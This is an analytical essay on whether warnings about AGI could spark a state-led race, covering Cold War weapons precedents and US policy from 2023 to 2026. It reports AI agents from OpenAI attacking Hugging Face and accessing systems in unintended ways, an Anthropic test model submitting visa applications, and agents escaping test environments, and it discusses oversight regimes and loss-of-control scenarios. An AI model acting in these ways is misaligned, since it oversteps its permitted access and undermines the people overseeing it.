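Flyorov's inference is a problem for people who want AI researchers to say less. If safety-minded researchers at leading AI companies stopped publishing to avoid starting a race, analysts in Beijing could read the gap as Flyorov did. Belfield himself lists researchers who "go dark" among the signs that a rival has begun a crash programme. An outsider cannot easily tell whether scientists have gone quiet out of caution or because a government has recruited them.

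### Ovchinnikov's memorandum

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s some officials in its defence ministry thought they were ineffective and that nuclear weapons had made them unnecessary. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov then took up the subject.

Soviet biology was far behind the West's because the state had for decades backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted the country to catch up in genetic engineering, and Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that he saw military money as the quickest way to do it. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum saying that new biological weapons were vital to national defence. He could also argue that the US Defense Department was likely to use the new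 techniques to make deadlier germs. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal.

Ovchinnikov had a strong ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and needed an answer to its critics. Between 1969 and 1971 Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, with factories able to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. From 1975 the programme broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed.

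President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, but the Soviet secret police told scientists in the weapons laboratories that the United States was still doing offensive research. Soviet military intelligence also routinely exaggerated American capabilities. In 1970 an American military journal published an article about weapons that would attack particular ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers would have taken it as a sign of official policy, because a Soviet journal would hardly have printed such an article without approval.

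The FBI and the Army also fed the belief directly through a double agent, who told the Soviets, falsely, that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme after 1969. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. But he and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 book that the false stories may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Both can be true, since the lie could have enlarged one part of a programme that Soviet leaders had already decided on.

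Much of this history rests on second-hand evidence. The government documents are still secret, and Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described Ovchinnikov's memorandum, had only heard about it from friends. If the account is right, Ovchinnikov wanted money for science, found that a threat from abroad would bring it, and intended the result. His case is a better guide to how AI companies might seek government funding than to how safety advocates' warnings might backfire.

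### Ellsberg and the missile gap

Daniel Ellsberg first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, when American fear of Soviet missiles was at its height. The Gaither Report, written by a panel of experts, had warned President Eisenhower in November 1957 that the country was falling behind. The Air Force and CIA estimated that the Soviets would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps sooner, and thousands later in the decade. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter an attack, and he turned down RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect.

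In 1961 American intelligence found only four Soviet missiles. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg was most struck that the Soviets could have built many more in the three years since their first tests and had chosen not to. They had let pass the one period in which they could have threatened a disarming strike, so his assumption that they were bent on conquest like Hitler was probably wrong too.

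The government classified the new estimate above top secret, so the myth of the gap persisted. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a speech influenced by Ellsberg that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. They responded with two nuclear tests, one of them the largest nuclear explosion ever. Belfield thinks the episode may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

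Belfield believes the alarm brought the American build-up forward by about five years, and that it would not have happened without the experts. But the Soviet launch of Sputnik, Air Force lobbying and the 1960 election campaign, in which Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the gap, also encouraged the build-up. The experts supplied the frightening numbers, but nobody can say how much smaller the build-up would have been if they had been more cautious.

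### Belfield's lessons

Belfield fears that AI safety experts will one day call for a crash programme themselves, after concluding that a reckless rival has a real chance (more than 10%) of reaching AGI first. In 2022 he estimated that such a programme would cost about $84 billion a year at 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. He noticed that the AI risk community resembled RAND in the 1950s, with the same urgency, all-hours work and sense of knowing something the public did not.

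The mistakes he describes lead him to advise making sure that a race exists, being wary of secrecy and not giving up influence too easily. He suggests checking a rival's spending, its use of computing power and the movements of its best researchers for signs of a crash programme. He distrusts secrecy because officials silenced Rotblat and buried the 1961 missile estimate. Ellsberg said his clearances had been his "undoing", because the secret estimates he could read were wrong and he trusted them more for being secret.

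Belfield thinks scientists have this influence because governments cannot build such weapons without them. A reader objected that Szilard and his colleagues had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield answered that he meant experts should not join a race merely because it looks inevitable, and should be ready to leave a project that is no longer justified.

Another reader thought Belfield was judging with hindsight, because in 1939 nobody could rule out that Hitler would get the bomb first, and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. Belfield largely agreed. He thinks the physicists' decision was arguably right given what they knew, and that better information in 1942 could have changed it. But Rotblat's colleagues had that information in 1944 and carried on, so accurate intelligence would have to arrive before a project becomes hard to stop.

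His advice would protect a government from experts who mistakenly believe there is a rival. It would be less useful to an adviser who opposes any race and fears that officials will start one anyway. That adviser can still tell officials plainly what is and is not known about Chinese plans.

A commenter on the essay gave an example closer to the worry. Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme before the Second World War because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, and the Japanese assumed that the West already had such weapons. If that is true, a call for restraint helped to cause what it was meant to prevent. The commenter offered no evidence, so the claim is only a lead for historians to check.

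### Warnings that helped bring restraint

Biologists had more success with Nixon. Matthew Meselson of Harvard had learned about the American biological weapons programme as a government consultant in 1963 and had campaigned against it since. He sent papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, arguing that the weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear arms, while their spread would give poorer states a cheap way to kill on a large scale. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the government destroyed its stocks and converted the laboratories.

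Other circumstances helped Meselson's argument. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of the policy, and a 1968 nerve gas accident in Utah that killed thousands of sheep had turned public opinion against both chemical and biological weapons. Officials also doubted that the weapons were militarily useful.

The American renunciation of biological weapons led to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union. The American and Soviet governments dropped on-site inspections from the British draft of the treaty, though inspections were the best chance of catching the Soviet violations. Inspections might also have reassured the Soviets about America. The Soviet health minister complained that his 1972 tour of former American weapons laboratories was superficial.

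In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, including some that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that researchers should still not do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned their proposals into guidelines the following year.

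Berg's group did not need to persuade a president or a general, because their fellow scientists ran the laboratories and could stop the experiments themselves. Those scientists also mostly depended on public grants, which the government could make conditional on safety. The group left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. By then, Ovchinnikov's colleagues were secretly applying the same techniques to weapons, and the conference's rules did not stop them.

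In 1949 the American scientists Robert Oppenheimer, James Conant, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which they knew could be vastly more powerful than the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had just tested its first nuclear weapon, years before most American officials expected it to, and President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Belfield notes that the scientists who had opposed the programme then kept working on it.

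### What differed

| Case | Feared rival | War | Military value, as officials saw it | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein to Roosevelt, 1939 | Germany | In Europe | Unproven until 1941 | Research | Committee, then a bomb |
| Flyorov to Stalin, 1942 | Germany, Britain and the US | Yes | High, after spies' reports | Research | Small project, then a crash programme in 1945 |
| Hydrogen bomb advisers, 1949 | Soviet Union | Cold War | High | Restraint | Refusal |
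| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Soviet Union | Cold War | High | More missiles | Rapid build-up |
| Meselson to Kissinger, 1969 | None thought to be well ahead | In Vietnam | Low | Renunciation | Renunciation |
| Ovchinnikov, 1970–71 | US | Cold War | Disputed | New programme | Vast secret programme |
| Asilomar, 1975 | None | None relevant | Not treated as a weapon | Pause, then rules | Safety guidelines |

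Governments eventually granted every request for a programme, and every programme in the table followed a claim that a rival was working on the same weapon. Scientists' requests for restraint succeeded where officials saw no rival ahead and little military value. War probably mattered too, since Belfield doubts that the United States would have spent so heavily on the bomb in peacetime. But war alone does not explain the pattern, because Ovchinnikov won approval for his programme while relations with Washington were improving.

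The hydrogen bomb is a reason to doubt that safety advocates will be fine as long as they ask for restraint. People warning about AGI today want restraint, as Oppenheimer's group did, but they are talking to officials who believe that the technology is extremely useful and that a rival is close. In those two respects, their position is more like that of the scientists in 1949 than in 1969 or 1975. The 1949 case differs somewhat from what hesitant advocates fear, because the physicists did not give Truman the idea of a hydrogen bomb. Others were already pressing for it, and the programme would have gone ahead if the physicists had kept quiet. Their warning failed to stop the programme, but there is no sign that it backfired.

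In 1949 an official could accept everything the physicists said about the bomb's destructiveness and still want one for deterrence, but that reasoning would be harder for an official who accepted the danger of losing control of AGI.

### A small and famous sample

Seven cases are too few to separate the influence of rivalry from that of war or usefulness, especially since several are connected. The same British report reached both Roosevelt's government and Stalin's, and the American renunciation shaped the Soviet programme that followed.

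The cases are also well known because something dramatic happened. One reader pointed out that Belfield had based his argument on two examples in which experts overestimated a rival, and had only briefly mentioned that they also underestimate rivals. American officials, for instance, had expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield accepted the criticism and said he had meant to write a cautionary tale, not to measure how often experts are wrong about races.

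Warnings that officials ignored are the hardest to count. Maslov's letter survives in a collection of Soviet atomic documents, which exists because the Soviet Union eventually built a bomb. Szilard's failure to interest British physicists in 1935 is well known because he helped write Einstein's letter to Roosevelt four years later. There must be many letters about technologies that never worked, or that governments quietly regulated, and historians have had little reason to look for them. A fair estimate of how often a scientist's warning starts a weapons programme would include those letters, and would probably be lower than one would guess from the famous cases.

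## What the US government did after warnings about AGI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, scientists, forecasters and the heads of the companies trying to build AGI have given American officials many warnings about it. These are a more direct guide to how officials treat such a warning than the letters about uranium and germs. The warnings were so frequent that one came before almost every government decision about AI. But some of those decisions had other obvious causes, and officials had begun work on a few of them before the warning arrived.

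### The Biden administration

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI. Both texts addressed the public and the industry as well as governments, and neither proposed a national programme to build AGI.

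No government ordered a pause in AI development. In July 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies, and on 30 October he signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Two days later, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute to test advanced models and signed a declaration on AI risks with China and other countries.

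The warnings probably contributed to these cautious steps. Biden's reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No known model had used that many, so the rule's drafters must have been thinking about future systems. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and much of the order dealt with fraud, discrimination and jobs, which would have worried officials without any talk of extinction.

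The administration was also competing with China. It had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before either warning. In October 2024, Biden's national security memorandum told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and made it a priority to protect American AI companies from spies. It also gave the new institute a central role in testing companies' models. The accompanying rules kept humans in decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November. The Commission recommended an AGI programme that same month, when Biden had two months left in office, and he did not take it up.

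### Vance and *AI 2027*

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters had published for general readers a month earlier. In one of its two endings, American developers keep racing against China and lose control of their AI, which then kills almost everyone. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if the technology became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

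Vance's response is the clearest public example of a senior official answering a warning about loss of control with a worry about a rival. The forecasters had described that danger, so his answer cannot be blamed on a briefing that mentioned only AGI's power. But he had dismissed safety as a subject two months before they published. He also said he was unsure, and he did not propose a government programme.

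In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the plan's purpose as finding and removing regulations that held back American AI. The plan also called for research on controlling and understanding AI systems, and for the government to test leading models for national security risks. It set no deadline for AGI and created no government laboratory to build it.

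### The warnings of 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He credited American leadership to the industry's talent and to his refusal to "stifle" it with regulation, but he also wrote that advanced AI created "new national security considerations" that required agencies to act together. The administration was already combining deregulation with some attention to security before the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

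Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, the same week that Jacob Coxon resigned and Scott Bessent replied that China would not pause. Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. According to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #197*), OpenAI later let in outside evaluators, at least in some form.

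On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. The audience included the governments of the United States and China, whose leaders were about to meet in Washington. Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors, so the effect of his warning is especially hard to trace. Campaign groups such as ControlAI were also briefing individual legislators.

Trump immediately refused any slowdown. On the morning of his summit with Xi on 24 September, he said AI would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi used the summit to urge safeguards, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Two days later Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump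 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covered the summit and its results).

Amodei had proposed pacing across the industry and cooperation abroad, partly because of the worry about China that Trump and Bessent raised. He had not asked the United States to stop alone. It is unclear whether Trump had read the essay, but he responded to the warnings as if they were proposals for a unilateral halt.

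### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised four layers of oversight.

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
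2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Listed companies use much the same arrangement for their accounts. It suits problems that a careful company can find and correct by itself, but it does not cover a system that becomes too capable for any auditor to judge. The signatories did not promise to stop or slow down if that happened. They said it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

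Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the government would not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That fairly describes the accord's approach to speed, though outside auditors would give companies less freedom than they had before.

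The accord included the outside evaluators Amodei had asked for, but in a looser form. He had also asked the industry to coordinate on the pace of development, but the companies agreed only to meet about safety standards. The resemblance suggests that his essay may have had some influence on the accord. The summer's security incidents may have had some too, because the companies specifically promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which OpenAI's agents had done in July.

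On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. He told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, his reasoning was that the old name no longer fit the best current systems.

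The new name may make warnings harder to get across, because an official who calls today's chatbots "super intelligence" may mistake a warning about superintelligence for a complaint about products that already work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members.

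Hesitant advocates could see the Super Intelligence Force as confirming their fears. Trump tasked it with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and put the country's top intelligence official in charge. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

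The Force's work so far looks less like a race. Trump gave it 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, including how companies should report breaches and hacks. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no legal authority. It can coordinate agencies and pressure companies, but it cannot take over companies or decide what they train.

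The leaders adopted a charter at their first official meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120-day clock and set a deadline in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules. In the same week they warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to fix problems. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

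Michael is building the system through which companies will report incidents of AI systems escaping their limits. It could give the government its first regular evidence of how often this happens. But a company that reports how its model broke into a network also tells a senior Pentagon official that the model is both hard to control and good at breaking into networks. He could respond by asking for stricter controls or by asking for the model.

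By 3 December the Force had set dates for some of the accord's general promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim for their board committees to meet by then. The companies set their own controls and choose their own auditors, so the deadlines make it possible to check whether they did what they promised, but not whether their models are safe.

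The Justice Department created its own task force in October and announced it in November. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors are to protect American leadership from "misuse" of AI by foreign states and criminals, coordinate cases, and advise on laws that promote AI without "burdensome regulation". They treat people who misuse AI as the danger, a more familiar problem for them than an AI that its own developers cannot control.

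### Talks with China

Before Trump and Xi met in September, American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI while Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety.

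Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He described competition as a separate matter. "We must stay ahead," he said, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

It is hard to judge how much the leaders agreed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government had put the military agreement in a written statement. Bessent's word "major" would exclude many decisions in a war. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. That is broader than what Bessent described, because it would also cover a civilian system that escaped its developers' control.

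Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for him and noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the same press conference, he said that "whoever wins SI wins".

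An official who believed the whole warning might still talk about winning, but belief in the danger should make winning less attractive. Trump gave no sign of drawing that conclusion. He told Fox News that he wanted moderate regulations, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that China was probably many years behind in making its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US government could use a large lead in chips either to negotiate a slowdown from a safe position or to stay ahead in the race during talks.

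### Racing, caution or both

| Warning | Audience | Message | What followed | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two public statements, 2023 | Public, industry and governments | Advanced AI could be catastrophic | Voluntary promises, a reporting rule and a testing institute | Probable, though ChatGPT had already alarmed officials |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | General readers, including Vance | A race could end in loss of control | Vance's doubts about pausing | He was responding to it, but held similar views before |
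| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Industry and governments | Pace development, admit evaluators, cooperate abroad | The accord | Plausible for outside auditors, weak for the rest |
| Briefing of the UN Security Council, September 2026 | Governments | AI poses serious risks | An agreement to continue US-China talks | Weak, because the talks had already begun |
| Hinton's briefing, 2026 | Members of Congress | Given behind closed doors | No known decision | Unknown |

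None of the official responses amounts to a Manhattan Project. Officials have not taken charge of what companies build, concentrated computing power in one programme or made the most advanced research secret. A hidden programme is possible, though its electricity use would probably reveal it. The administration meets only one of the four tests, the aim of reaching AGI first, and even that is clearer in its speeches than in its orders.

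The chip controls and the faster adoption of military AI fit a race with China. On 30 September, the day after the accord, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a new command for autonomous warfare. The Force's warning to companies about late incident reports and the dialogue with China were cautious steps. Most of the main decisions combined racing with caution. In the accord, the companies promised more oversight, but the government did not restrict how fast they worked. The government also agreed to human control of military AI, while Bessent insisted that America stay ahead.

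Some members of Congress have gone much further towards caution. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human responsibility and skill in military uses of AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans might not be able to control a superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared it and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which she accepted was near enough to require action before 2027. But Ansari does not run an intelligence agency or command forces that a rival might overtake, and she may have been worried before she read Wang's essay.

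### Other explanations

The administration's policy towards China explains most of the racing language, even without the influence of safety advocates. Biden's chip controls came before the warnings of 2023, and Trump's 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, came before those of 2026. On its website for the new initiatives, the White House now says of the race, "We intend to win it", and claims that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the rewards. The 2025 plan made the same claim about AI in nearly the same words. The claim is about selling American chips and models around the world, which a country could do successfully without being the first to build AGI.

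Safety warnings may still have made the stakes sound higher. "Whoever wins SI wins" is a stronger claim than one about market share and closer to the views of people who expect a decisive strategic advantage. But company executives had also been telling officials for years that AI would transform the world, often while asking for fewer rules or faster permits. In his remarks, Trump did not identify whom he was repeating.

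Commercial interest best explains why the accord is voluntary. The companies that signed it are among the most valuable in the world, and Trump gave lost value as his reason for limiting regulation. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, the market fell so far when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November that Trump intervened to reinstate him. The administration has also been divided over how many chips to sell to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favours sales, while Bessent is more cautious. This division suggests that the government has not put beating China to AGI above all else.

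Commercial interest also affects how officials hear the warnings. Anthropic went public in November, two months after Amodei's essay. An official could dismiss his fears as advertising for a powerful product, or take them more seriously because he was asking for limits on his own company. The warning would do little if the official dismissed it, but he or she might still remember what it said about power.

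The security incidents are the best explanation for the cautious measures. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reported that Trump had promised an AI task force about a month before he created one, which would put his promise in early September, after the attack on Hugging Face and probably before Amodei's essay. Incidents continued through the autumn. In mid-November, Zvi's *AI #195* described another rise in computer failures, which those responsible mostly attributed to overloaded systems or rushed repairs rather than attacks. By the time Trump announced the joint guardrails, he had replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages. Voters from both parties had also just shown in the midterms that they opposed unchecked data centre growth.

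The warnings may have affected how officials understood those incidents. Safety researchers had long predicted that capable agents would break out of test environments to complete their tasks, so officials who had heard them could recognise the attack on Hugging Face as an early example of a larger problem. Without the warnings, they might have treated it as an ordinary hack. The science advisers' study of "model control" is some evidence that the broader interpretation reached the Force, though the hack alone might have prompted the study.

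In early December officials had to respond to a much more specific warning, that AI companies had made discoveries that threatened some of the encryption protecting computer networks. The White House cyber office, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency issued a joint statement, and the government and eight large companies urged a rapid move to newer kinds of encryption. Officials also told the public that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". An intelligence agency might want to keep new ways to break codes for itself, and the agencies may be studying them in private, but in public they helped people defend against the new methods. Officials knew what weakness to repair and how to repair it, and nobody can yet tell them either for loss of control.

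## Whether a state-led race is worse than the alternatives

Whether a state-led race would be worse depends on the alternative. By late 2026, private companies in the United States were already racing and had promised to oversee themselves. A national project would replace that race or add to it, but many critics compare a state-led race with other alternatives. Katzke and Futerman compare it with an agreement under which neither the United States nor China builds superintelligence, and Tegmark compares it with a world in which nobody builds AGI. They could both be right even if a national project were no more dangerous than the companies.

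Barnett and Scher compare a national project with the private race, but their ratings are judgements, so the ratings' value depends on the reasons behind them.

### The danger of war

Advocates of racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

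Nuclear powers deter one another because each could retaliate after an attack. An American system that could destroy China's ability to retaliate would threaten the survival of the Chinese state, so Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They might target data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

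Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and a problem with each. Chinese leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but such a large project would be hard to conceal. Or Chinese leaders might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would have none of the spare time that supporters of a project want to spend on safety.

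If Chinese spies could steal the research, China would keep up. Better security would not solve the problem, because stopping the theft would give China more reason to attack.

The weakest step in the argument against a race is the claim that fear would lead to an attack. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, doubt that China or the United States would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless. Cyberattacks might not stop the work. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a shift in power. They also worry that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could become the site of a conflict neither side planned.

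Katzke and Futerman cite the *Intelligence Rising* game, in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, though starting a war in a game has no real consequences for the players.

The argument also applies to private companies. If superintelligence would be decisive, a well-informed Chinese leader should fear it whoever builds it, because Washington could take over a company's system as soon as it worked. Barnett and Scher think appearances would still matter. A programme that officials described as a Manhattan Project would openly signal that the US government wants to disempower China. While companies develop AI as ordinary business, the government sends no such signal, and China may not feel forced to race or to sabotage American work.

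This is a good reason to expect a greater danger of war from a state project, but the difference may be smaller than it was in 2024. The White House already says it intends to win a race for "Super Intelligence", so Chinese officials can see that intention even without a national project.

Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals who see American AI as a severe threat may become more willing to take extreme preventive action, even if AI never becomes able to shift the balance of power dramatically. They suggest that the United States could reduce this risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A government could try to do this while running its own AGI project, but if it had justified the project as a way to dominate its rivals, few of them would believe it.

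Not everyone thinks a faster race is more dangerous. The Perry World House collection considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues explain that this period could be dangerous because governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two rivals could each believe they would win a war. If ambiguity is the main problem, a faster race would end it sooner. But it would also give governments less time to agree on procedures for a crisis, and they might let AI make more military decisions to keep up.

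### Sabotage as a brake

Great powers might deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could start with cyberattacks or secret damage to a model and escalate to destroying data centres.

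Hendrycks and colleagues believe that officials in an ordinary race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind, an attitude they compare with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If they are right that rivals would sabotage a national project, the project would stall before its leaders could take that risk, and a warning that started one would do less harm than hesitant advocates fear.

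As precedents, Barnett and Scher mention the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. But for the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, each side would have to notice dangerous work and stop it within the other's "breakout time", the time a country needs to move secretly from permitted AI to something far more powerful. The laboratories would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that rival states could no longer see what they were doing or interfere.

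A state-led project would probably upset the balance of mutual threats, because its leaders would try hard to keep out foreign spies and saboteurs. The better they did so, the harder the project would be to sabotage, and the more a rival might feel it had to use force. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control in a world of mutual threats as medium, which is lower than under a national project or the private race, but they rate the risk of war as high.

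*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, calls the idea "compelling" but argues against great powers enforcing controls on AI by threatening to attack each other. It proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and making societies more resilient.

### Losing control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligence. But they argue that the risk is higher if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, because only very fast progress would produce such an advantage. If AI improved that quickly, perhaps because AI was doing the research, control methods that worked on one system might fail on a much more capable one a few weeks later, leaving researchers little time to find new ones. Competition would also draw people away from research on control.

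Only the last part of this argument depends on a race, and none of it depends on government ownership. A company whose AI improved that quickly would face the same problem.

In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, published the day after the Commission's report, Tegmark (2024) argued that a system better than humans at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. He said that nobody has a reliable way to control such a system, and that a race would leave no time to find one. He called the contest with China a "hopium war", fuelled by the delusion that the winner could control what it had built, and accused the commissioners of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable.

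Tegmark was right that the commissioners had not dealt with the problem, but he overstated how far experts agree. Katzke and Futerman say experts are divided on how hard control would be. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a survey the same year, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, which is quite alarming but not a consensus.

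Tegmark wants the United States to build what he calls "Tool AI", which would strengthen industry, medicine, science and defence without becoming AGI. The leading companies have not agreed to stop there either. If his argument is correct, what they were doing was already wrong before any official proposed a national project.

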